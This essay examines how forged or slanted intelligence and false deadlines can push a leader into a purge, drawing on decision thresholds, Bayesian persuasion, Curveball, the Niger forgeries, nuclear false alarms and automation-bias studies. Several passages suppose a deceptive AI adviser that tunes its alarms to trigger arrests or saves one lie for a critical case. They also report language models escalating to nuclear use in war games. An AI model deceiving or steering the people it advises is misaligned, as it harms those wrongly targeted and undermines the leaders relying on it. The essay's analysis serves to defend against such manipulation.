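The known cases leave out the best forgeries, which nobody has detected, as well as the attempts that failed quietly, and it isn't clear which group is larger. Historians still list a forged coup plan as a real plot if nobody has found the mistake in it. People know about Sledgehammer because the forgers left the name of a typeface in their files, and they know many of the details of the Bleuite because Léger talked about it. The known cases are good evidence that forged reports can lead to a purge, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how likely any one attempt is to succeed.

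A low success rate would be less reassuring than it sounds if forgeries take little effort. Someone whose forgeries each have a one in ten chance of working has about a 52% chance of at least one success in seven tries, as long as the failures don't put anyone on guard. Earlier failures seem not to have done so in Turkey. Much of the country believed the Sledgehammer allegations five years after the embassy recognised a coup plan as a forgery, and less than a year after the arrest at Kayseri.

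## How an unverifiable warning can move even a careful leader

A leader can act on a false warning without being gullible. She may think it is probably wrong and still arrest the general, because she fears a coup much more than an unnecessary purge. The judges in the Sledgehammer trial ignored evidence they could easily have checked, whereas the president on Monday evening might correctly weigh all the evidence she has and still jail forty-one innocent people.

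### The action threshold

Doctors face a similar choice when they must decide on treatment before they can be certain that a patient has a dangerous disease. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. Pauker and Kassirer described the usual way to formalise this choice in 1975. As *The threshold model revisited* explains, they looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected value.

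For the president, let *p* be the probability that the plot is real. Let *C* be the cost of purging innocent people, and *L* the loss from a missed plot, meaning how much worse off she is if she leaves a real plot alone than if she stops it. If she orders the arrests, she pays *C* whenever there is no plot, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If she does nothing, her expected cost is *pL*. Arresting the officers is better for her when

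*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is her *action threshold*. It would be 50% if a missed plot and a needless purge were equally bad, but it falls to 10% if she thinks a missed plot would be nine times as bad.

Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance that the general is planning a coup. Her adviser is fairly reliable, and warns her in 90% of the months with a plot and 5% of the months without one. In 1,000 months there would be 20 plots, and she would be warned about 18 of them. She would also get 49 false warnings in the other 980 months. So 18 of the 67 warnings would be true, and a warning raises the probability of a plot from 2% to about 27%.

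That is well above 10%, so she arrests the general, although about three in four such warnings are false. She could know this and still prefer to act, because arresting people after all 67 warnings would mean a loss of 49*C*, while ignoring all 67 would mean a loss of 162*C* (18 × 9*C*). She will also have trouble learning how often the warnings are false, since each arrest prevents her from seeing what would have happened without it, which is the best test of the warning.

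An adviser can also lower the leader's threshold for making arrests by convincing her that a coup would be far worse than a needless purge. If she came to believe it would be 49 times as bad, her threshold would fall to 2%, the chance of a plot before she has heard anything. Any warning even slightly more common in months with a plot than in quiet ones would then justify arrests. If Stalin's "5% of truth" was his threshold for acting on a denunciation, he thought a missed conspirator was nineteen times as bad as a wrongly accused officer. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, draw a similar conclusion from a model that they compare with Stalin's archives. A dictator with poor information about his enemies can rationally kill and imprison people knowing that many of them are innocent, while still sincerely believing in the plot.

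### What a check is worth

Suppose the president can first have someone check the army's fuel records. This check finds signs of a coup in 80% of real plots and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases with no plot. A positive result raises the probability of a plot from 27% to about 75%. A negative result lowers it to about 7.5%, which is below her threshold, so she leaves the general alone. She hasn't cleared him completely, since 7.5% is still almost four times the 2% she started with.

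Over the 67 warnings, the check would cut needless purges from 49 to about 5, but she would miss between three and four real plots that she would otherwise have stopped. Her total loss would fall from 49*C* to about 37*C*, so checking is worthwhile if it takes no time.

Checking isn't always worthwhile. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes how doctors do nothing when a disease is unlikely enough, treat without testing when it is likely enough, and test in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out, for tuberculosis, how these boundaries depend on the test's accuracy. The president should check the fuel records if she thinks the probability of a plot is between about 1.4% and 33%. Below that range, even a positive result would leave the probability under 10%, and above it, even a negative result would leave it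 over 10%. At 27% she should check, but she is close to the point where she should act without checking.

### How long she can afford to wait

A check takes time, and a real plotter might strike before it is finished. Let *q* be the chance of that if the plot is real, and suppose the leader loses the full *L* in such a strike.

Checking saves her about 11.7*C* over the 67 warnings if nobody strikes during the check. Each percentage point of *q* reduces that saving by about 1.3*C*, because another 1% of the 18 real plotters would strike during the check, and she would otherwise have caught 80% of them, saving 9*C* each. Waiting is therefore better as long as *q* is below about 9% (11.7 ÷ 1.3).

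That is a low limit. She thinks there is only a 27% chance that the plot is real, so a *q* of 9% puts the overall chance of a coup during the check below 2.5%. That risk is enough to make it reasonable, on her own values, to jail forty-one people without looking at the fuel records.

Manufactured urgency works by pushing her estimate of *q* above the limit. If real plotters were equally likely to strike on any of the next thirty days, *q* for a one-day check would be about 3%, and she should wait. An adviser can get her to skip the check without making the plot seem any more likely, by convincing her that if there is a plot, it has a better than one in eleven chance of starting tomorrow.

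The Thursday date isn't enough by itself, because if the general really means to strike then, she is safe on Tuesday and Wednesday and has two days to check. The adviser must therefore also claim that questions would alert the general. If she believes this, *q* is close to 100% for a telephone call to the general's staff, but still close to zero for a check he can't notice.

She can also raise the limit by reducing the damage a strike would do during the check. If leaving the capital for a day would halve that damage, she could wait as long as *q* was below about 24%.

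### The same report twice

Now suppose the police chief also tells her that the general is about to strike. If his warning is as accurate as the adviser's and independent of it, the probability of a plot rises from 27% to about 87%. But if his analyst read the same forged order, the chief's warning adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 27%.

If she counts the copy as a separate report, waiting to check the fuel records will also seem pointless. With her estimate at 87%, a negative result would still leave it at about 60%, six times her threshold. At the correct figure of 27%, the same result would have brought her estimate below the threshold and saved the general.

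### Curveball

American intelligence agencies made a similar mistake before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In October 2002 they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they thought it had mobile factories for making them. The WMD Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the failure, found in its *Case Study* that nearly all the information about these factories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. He had made it up, probably to get permanent asylum.

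American analysts couldn't question the informant known as Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and told the Americans that he would refuse to speak to them. The Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001, but it didn't check whether he was reliable because it considered that the analysts' job.

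The October estimate attributed the factories to multiple sources, but all but the main source had supplied only one report each. One of them later retracted his report. The Pentagon had declared another a fabricator five months before the estimate but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again. The commission also criticised the president's daily briefing, in which frequent short items on the same subject seem to confirm one another even when they all come from one person.

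Curveball's defenders at the CIA pointed out that his reports were detailed and technically sound, and that other intelligence confirmed the buildings he described. A CIA officer who distrusted him replied that this only showed he had been there. She was right, because an engineer who knew the buildings could describe them equally well whether or not anyone was making weapons inside. Such details should hardly have affected the CIA's estimate of whether anyone was.

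One check did contradict his account. In 2001 two foreign services noticed from images of a site that a wall blocked the path his mobile laboratories supposedly used. Analysts dismissed this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. Some analysts reasoned the same way about the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying. When Iraq said, truthfully, that the tubes were for rockets, they took this as a cover story and therefore as further evidence of a nuclear programme. Checking is useless to someone who reasons like this. If the president takes innocent fuel records as proof that the plotters are careful, she will arrest the general whatever is in them.

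In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, but that the service would officially deny this. The division chief thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence. So even an official who knew the source was weak felt reassured by independent sources that didn't exist. His division raised its doubts several times that winter, though the CIA's two most senior officials later said they didn't remember hearing them from him. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who presented the mobile factories to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003. The CIA finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and he couldn't explain the wall.

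### The Niger letters

Curveball's story came through one foreign intelligence service, but the claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger came through several, so it looked better supported than it was.

Between October 2001 and March 2002, a foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's, sent the CIA three reports about an agreement to supply 500 tons of uranium. The reports were based on forged letters that the CIA had not seen. The agency was suitably careful at first, and wrote in February 2002 that the information came "exclusively" from one foreign service and lacked crucial details, according to a declassified summary, the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*.

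The CIA tried to check the claim by sending Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger, where former officials told him they knew of no such contract. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), this made little difference. Analysts had expected Niger to deny a deal whether or not there was one, which was a fair reason to give the denials little weight. But they were interested to hear that a former prime minister had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and thought it wanted to discuss uranium. The trip could therefore strengthen the claim but was unlikely to weaken it.

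Other governments then seemed to confirm the story. In September 2002 Britain announced that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and in November a French official told the State Department that France had information about an attempt to buy it from Niger. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* records that the French assessment came from the same forged letters. The Americans didn't learn this until 4 March 2003, a month after they had told UN inspectors that "two streams of reporting" suggested Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, but that they couldn't confirm the reports.

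The letters had reached the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002, through an Italian journalist. A State Department analyst thought a stamp on them looked odd. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*, the letters came with a paper about a secret military campaign by two bitter enemies, Iraq and Iran, run from Niger's embassy in Rome. The analyst concluded that all the documents were probably suspect, and his bureau told the other agencies of its doubts. The CIA's analysts didn't get copies until January. Even then, according to the Senate committee's *Niger Conclusions*, they didn't examine them carefully enough to see the obvious problems. The translation they received in February didn't help, because it didn't reproduce the mistakes in grammar and format.

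On 28 January, President George W. Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraq's attempts to buy African uranium. A week later, American officials gave the letters to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors were working in Iraq. The inspectors compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and on 3 March they told the Americans that the letters were forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. On 7 March, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the documents were "not authentic". The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days later, did not dispute this.

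The inspectors needed less than a month, and the Americans could have done the same work the previous October. The inspectors had an independent channel, meaning a source that does not share the errors or interests of the source being checked. Theirs was a set of real letters that the forgers had never touched, whereas the intelligence services had mostly compared one another's reports.

Britain stood by its claim. PBS (2004) reported that Lord Butler's official British review found that the claim didn't depend on the forged letters. Britain has not published its other evidence, so outsiders can't tell how independent it was. After the war, American investigators found no sign that Iraq had tried to buy uranium abroad.

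Neither Curveball nor the letters led to a purge, and they may not have caused the war. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The Arms Control Association blames senior officials more, for overlooking doubts their own agencies had raised. Vice President Dick Cheney said on 16 March that the IAEA was wrong, and the invasion began three days later. A better check would have made little difference to officials who had already decided on war.

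### Persuasion without lying

An adviser can make a purge more likely without forging evidence or lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly.

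If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in every 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less precise investigation, which points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. Exactly half of the defendants it points to are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She now convicts 60 in every 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

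Because the judge is perfectly rational, her beliefs after the investigation must average out to the 30% she started with, which limits what the prosecutor can do. If her belief always ends up at either 50% or zero, it can reach 50% in at most 30/50, or 60%, of cases. In general, the highest possible rate of action is the prior probability divided by the threshold. The president's prior is 2% and her threshold is 10%, so an honest adviser could get her to order arrests in at most 20% of months.

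Such an adviser might be an AI system that monitors the army, with settings that the president has seen and approved. If it raises an alarm at every unscheduled troop movement, it could detect every coup but also mistake a great many exercises for coups. The best design for an adviser who wants purges raises an alarm in every month with a real plot and in about 18% of quiet months. Over 1,000 months, that makes 200 alarms, of which 20 are real.

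The costs to the president over 1,000 months, assuming that nobody strikes during a check, would be:

| What she does | Needless purges | Missed plots | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 20 | 180*C* |
| Acts on every ordinary warning | 49 | 2 | 67*C* |
| Checks every ordinary warning first | about 5 | about 6 | about 55*C* |
| Acts on every alarm from the adviser who wants purges | 180 | 0 | 180*C* |

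The leader gains nothing from the adviser who wants purges, even though every alarm is honest and she never misses a plot. Each alarm brings her exactly to the point where acting and not acting are equally good.

An adviser who aims for the president's exact threshold can easily miss it. If her threshold were really 11%, an alarm that brought her to 10% would never lead to an arrest. Robertson extends the example to a judge who especially dreads convicting innocent people, and finds that the prosecutor must know exactly how strong that dread is to succeed. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty. A human newcomer would have difficulty estimating the president's threshold, but an AI system that had helped her with hundreds of decisions might estimate it quite well.

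### Forgers she trusts and liars she knows

The 20% limit applies only if the adviser reports honestly and the president knows how the alarms come about. A forger whom she trusts can produce a convincing warning in any month, and each time she will put the chance of a plot at 27% and order the arrests. An accusation from a known liar, who she is sure would accuse the general whether or not he was plotting, gives her no information, so her estimate stays at 2%.

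Most advisers are somewhere between the two. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the listener knows that someone may have influenced a report but can't tell whether anyone did. Suppose the president thinks there is a 10% chance that her adviser would have given Monday's warning regardless of the facts. The warning then raises the probability of a plot to only about 11%, which is just enough for her to act. If she instead thinks there is a 20% chance, the probability of a plot is about 7% and she does nothing. She should stop acting on the warning once her suspicion passes about 12%.

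A deceptive AI can therefore sway her with one unsupported warning only if she trusts it very much, and a modest doubt about its motives would protect the general. But she has to hear about that doubt. In April 2002 a foreign service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was still inclined to believe much of what he said. Powell might have dropped the mobile factories from his speech if he had heard even this qualified doubt.

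### Where the arithmetic stops helping

No president knows that the chance of a plot before the warning is exactly 2%. If it were 0.5%, the same warning would raise it to only about 8%, and she should leave the general alone. Nobody could tell those two starting points apart in one evening. The threshold for acting is also hard to measure, even in medicine, where doctors see many patients. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that researchers still don't agree on how to measure it, and that it varies with how much weight each doctor and patient gives to the risks. The president can still use the calculation to see which guesses matter most, and then ask how many of them came from the adviser.

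*C* also includes only the harm she cares about. Suppose half of it is the damage to her army and half is the suffering of the people she jails. If she ignores their suffering, her threshold falls from 10% to about 5%. She would then arrest the general even after a negative check, because 7.5% is now enough. For a leader who has wanted him gone for years, a needless purge may be a benefit. *C* is then negative and the threshold is below zero, so she needs no evidence to arrest him.

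The model also includes only two choices for her, and in it the arrests always work. In reality they might fail, or provoke other officers into a coup, as Obote's move against Amin did in Uganda. She could also double the guard on the palace, or order the two battalions back to barracks and see whether they obey.

Finally, the arithmetic includes the deadline but not any effect it has on her reasoning. Experiments on time pressure give some reason to think she would reason less well with three days left than with a month.

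## What time pressure does to judgement

Several times between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet officers had only minutes to judge a report of a nuclear attack. Every report was false, and the officers realised it in time, usually because they could check it against a second source that was already running. The president on Monday evening has no such source, and her adviser has told her that looking for one would start the coup.

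### Alarms that left minutes

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet strike. A headline from the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, gives the number of missiles as 1,400. The same attack appeared at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, and in the Pentagon's command centre, so it didn't look like a local fault, as Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

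In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes and said that one fired from a submarine could arrive sooner. A president would have had only part of that time to order retaliation, three to seven minutes according to an estimate quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

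NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without him. But the satellites and radars that would have detected missiles showed no launches. Software that simulated an attack for testing had somehow got into the live system. The screens in three places had seemed to confirm one another, but all of them showed data from NORAD's computers.

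Accounts differ on how NORAD judged the alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes, and that after eight minutes NORAD was confident no attack was under way. The National Security Archive's headline says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that there was an attack. The first version is more likely. If NORAD had believed there was an attack, the next step would have been a conference that included the president, and Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had ever called one.

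At about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, reports that within two minutes bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also began to show 200 missiles, followed by 220 more that had supposedly landed already.

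According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. A faulty 46-cent chip was putting twos where there should have been zeros in NORAD's messages. Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 33 minutes. The fault produced another false attack on 6 June, and that alert lasted 17 minutes.

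On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missile launches. They reported one launch, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radars also detected no missiles. Petrov's argument about numbers would not have helped the Americans in 1979, when their screens showed an attack of the size they expected.

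### Who could see the sensors

These officers did well partly because they had practice. In 1979, American command posts held 78 conferences about signals of a possible threat to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. An officer who sees such a signal more than once a week knows that most are false alarms, but few presidents have heard enough coup warnings to know how often they are true.

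The duty officers also had a check that took almost no time. American satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine, and radar looked for the missile itself. Brown told Carter that the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so the officers suspected a false alarm from the start. Meanwhile they could take precautions, such as having crews start their engines, that were easier to reverse than a president's arrest of forty-one officers.

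People further from the sensors were in a worse position. Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that a military aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before he would wake the president, and the aide called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

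Gates connected this call with the 1979 alarm, but *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits the later date better, because the faulty chip produced numbers made of twos and zeros. If the later date is right, Brzezinski was preparing to recommend a nuclear war while the duty officers already thought the data were wrong. He had sensibly asked for confirmation, but the second call gave him a larger number from the same faulty source.

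This record offers only limited comfort, partly because a misjudged alarm might have left few historians to describe it. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, also argues that officials might have been jumpier if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A purge is likely to start in such conditions, when a leader already fears her army.

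The Americans made several changes afterwards. NORAD built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. A military history released by the National Security Archive records that in June 1980 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to confirm such warnings before moving forces. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

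### Six days in October

President John F. Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, and announced a naval blockade six days later. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the recorded meetings of his advisers during the crisis total 43 hours. If Kennedy had needed to decide in seven minutes, he would have had to choose from something like the list of options from the first day, including the dangerous ones that, as Singer notes, his advisers later dropped.

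It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from thinking longer, because Kennedy's advisers also received messages from Moscow and new photographs during the crisis. A slow crisis can also contain fast ones, as when American warning systems produced false alarms during those weeks, some of them through NORAD.

### Ten seconds to judge a slide

Experiments can separate haste from missing information by showing people the same material with and without a time limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The experts first worked alone. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with an AI system's estimates, about half of which were accurate. In each round, they judged half the images against a 10-second countdown.

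Rosbach and colleagues measured how often wrong advice overturned a right answer. They counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. Wrong advice did so in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) without the countdown and the same number with it. But the experts' average error in those cases was 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. With only 19 cases in each group, that difference could be chance, and the researchers didn't test it statistically.

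There is firmer evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI, though the average effect was small. On average, experts moved 48% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's without the countdown, and 54% of the way with it. If an expert working alone would say 20% and the AI says 60%, the expert's final answer would be about 39% without the countdown and 42% with it.

Relying on advice under time pressure can be reasonable. When the experts worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 points to 15.3. With the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. An adviser who is usually right is useful to someone with no time to think, but a deceptive adviser can exploit the same reliance on advice.

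Other experiments have had mixed results on how haste affects people's reliance on machines. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people under time pressure depended more on automation and another in which they depended less. In a third, people who had to quickly predict students' performance found it harder to move away from an AI's first suggestion. However, time pressure made no significant difference to how much an initial number influenced shoppers' price judgements. The effect probably depends on the task, and nobody seems to have tested one much like the president's.

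Studies of news headlines come closer to the problem of fabricated intelligence in that people have to tell true reports from false ones. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had 1,635 people judge headlines quickly while keeping something else in mind, and then let them reconsider. People believed false headlines more in their hurried answers, but their belief in true ones hardly changed. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) also found that people under time pressure were worse at telling true headlines from false, but no more inclined overall to call a headline true.

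Both studies suggest that haste makes people worse at spotting a false report. They differ on whether it makes people more gullible, which matters for the president. If it does, an accuser gains by hurrying her, but if haste only makes her judgement less accurate in both directions, it also makes her more likely to dismiss a real plot. Either way, these results are weak evidence about a leader who fears for her life and has a whole night to think, because a headline takes seconds to read and misjudging one has no consequences.

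### Deadlines in simulated wars

An AI adviser's recommendations may also change when it has a deadline. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. (This is the King's College London study that Singer thinks has little bearing on real wars.) On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. Nine games had no explicit deadline. In the other 12, the models knew that time would run out, for instance after turn 12 or 20.

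The results, leaving out three games in which a model played against itself, were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's. It was restrained without a deadline, which its opponents took advantage of, but used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Claude's stayed at about 850 with or without a deadline. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure might bias it "toward worst-case interpretations", but six turns later it chose a large nuclear strike. The simulation, which sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one to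 represent accidents, turned this strike into all-out war. The same rule caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

Payne didn't run the same scenario with and without a deadline. The games with deadlines included stories about regime survival and the fear of a first strike, which might make a model more aggressive even without a deadline. Payne thinks the deadlines are the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios, but admits that the design can't fully separate their effect from that of the stories.

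The escalation may have been reasonable. A side that is losing near the deadline has little to lose from a desperate gamble, because it can't recover once the game ends, and GPT-5.2 won more often by gambling. The games are therefore stronger evidence that deadlines change a model's recommendations than that they make them worse. The change is still a problem if the deadline is false. An aide who tells a chatbot that the general will strike on Thursday may get harsher advice than one who leaves out the date, even if the chatbot is honest.

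OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three models with newer ones, which may not behave the same way. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from August 2026, covers GPT-5.2 and some more recent models. It asked eight models about 151 invented situations, varying the leader's country and repeating every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 situations about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model, but every model chose to use them in less than 2% of its answers.

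Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, which raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear choices by 4.2 percentage points. They didn't test deadlines, so this shows that alarming wording can affect the model's choices without one. The effect was much smaller than the shift in GPT-5.2's choices in Payne's games, but single questions and long games are too different to compare closely.

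Inconsistent answers are a bigger concern for a leader in a hurry. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader with five minutes will probably ask once and assume the system would give the same answer again, while one with an hour might ask again and notice that the answer changes.

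Instructions can also make a model more cautious. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, had a small model play eight countries through a simulated two-week crisis. When they told it to write down ways to reduce tension before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%. They tested only one model, with ten runs for each instruction, but the result suggests that whoever writes an AI adviser's instructions has considerable influence over how drastic its advice is. The leader receiving that advice may never see the instructions.

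### Fake voices in a nuclear crisis

In December 2025 Erin Dumbacher, who works on nuclear policy, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that deepfakes, AI-made recordings that imitate real people, could mislead leaders in a nuclear crisis. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, raises the same danger in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). An adversary might fake a leader's statement during a crisis, when officials are under stress and more likely to trust what a machine shows them. Kimball adds in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI itself will shorten the time left for human judgement.

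The usual reply is that most crises allow more time. Shanahan accepts that leaders might have only minutes if they planned to launch before enemy missiles landed, but says that in other cases they could have days or weeks. That would usually be enough time to telephone the person in the recording or ask where the recording came from. A fake video also can't make a satellite detect a launch. It would be most dangerous if it coincided with a real technical fault, because officers who had just watched an enemy leader announce an attack might stop looking for the fault.

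A faked recording might work better against the general. Radar can't disprove a coup plot as it could a missile launch, and if the recording has him ordering two battalions into the capital, the president can't call him to check because the call would supposedly set off the coup.

### Where the deadline comes from

The warning at NORAD might have been false, but if it was true, the deadline depended on a missile's flight time, which nobody had to take on an informant's word. The president's deadline comes from the same adviser who accuses the general. If the president doubts the plot, she should doubt the date at least as much, because a real plot could easily have a different date.

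A leader whose adviser warns of a coup can't assume the deadline is invented, since a real coup can come within a day, as Sharif's fall in Pakistan did. But a real date usually has a cause, such as a parade, a rotation of the guard or a general's return from abroad, and people who have never heard the accusation can confirm whether that event is happening. Their confirmation doesn't prove the warning is real, because a forger can also choose the date of a real event. A date with no cause, or one that the adviser pushes back after nothing happens, should count against the adviser.

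None of the experiments shows that a deadline of hours or days would badly damage a leader's reasoning. The pathologists had ten seconds, and the average effect on them was small. Manufactured urgency probably does more harm by persuading the leader not to check the intelligence. Brzezinski thought quite clearly in those few minutes, but the false report was the only information he had until the third call.

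Some famous purges were also less hurried than one might expect. Hitler and Stalin took weeks or months over theirs, Stalin ignored Menzhinsky's warning against waiting in 1930, and the Turkish courts had no deadline. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a false deadline is more useful for getting a leader to go through with one night of arrests than for starting a long purge, when she usually has plenty of time to check the intelligence but also many reasons not to check it.

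## Whether officials trust machines too much

Officials may not check a warning because it comes from a machine that is usually right. *Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing something the machine didn't flag, when one could have known better. The president would make an error of commission if she arrested the general because her AI adviser falsely accused him. She would make an error of omission if she never asked about an exercise because the adviser's summary didn't mention one. People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, when they reject a machine's correct advice.

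### Why people stop checking

In a 2016 review cited in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who keeps catching mistakes has a reason to keep checking. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Jon McNeill, then the president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. It drove so well that he got busy with emails and calls and missed his exits.

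It can be sensible for officials to stop checking a machine that is rarely wrong. Suppose a check takes an hour and always finds any mistake. If the machine is wrong one time in ten, checking is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than ten hours. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, that threshold rises to a thousand hours. An official who reads hundreds of AI summaries a week can reasonably accept most of them unchecked.

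This reasoning assumes that the machine is as likely to be wrong about one thing as another, but a deceptive AI could be right 999 times and save its one lie for the general. Jailing forty-one innocent officers would do enough harm to justify checking the machine's claim even if it erred only once in a thousand times, but after so many accurate reports the president may have stopped checking.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer.

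Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The software was not an AI, but officials still found it easier to believe that hundreds of their colleagues were thieves than that the software was wrong. The growing number of accused should have made them suspect the software more, but each new case could also look like confirmation that theft was widespread. A president whose AI keeps flagging more officers as disloyal could make the same mistake.

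### Nine thousand people and 236 cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured errors of commission in a military-themed task. They tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from pictures whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

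After five practice rounds with feedback, people did ten rounds with either seven or ten seconds to answer. In the last five, which were harder, one of the three features was completely hidden. After answering, most people received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". The researchers randomly chose the type of adviser, its level of testing, and whether its advice was right. In a ninth condition, people received no advice and had to keep their first answer.

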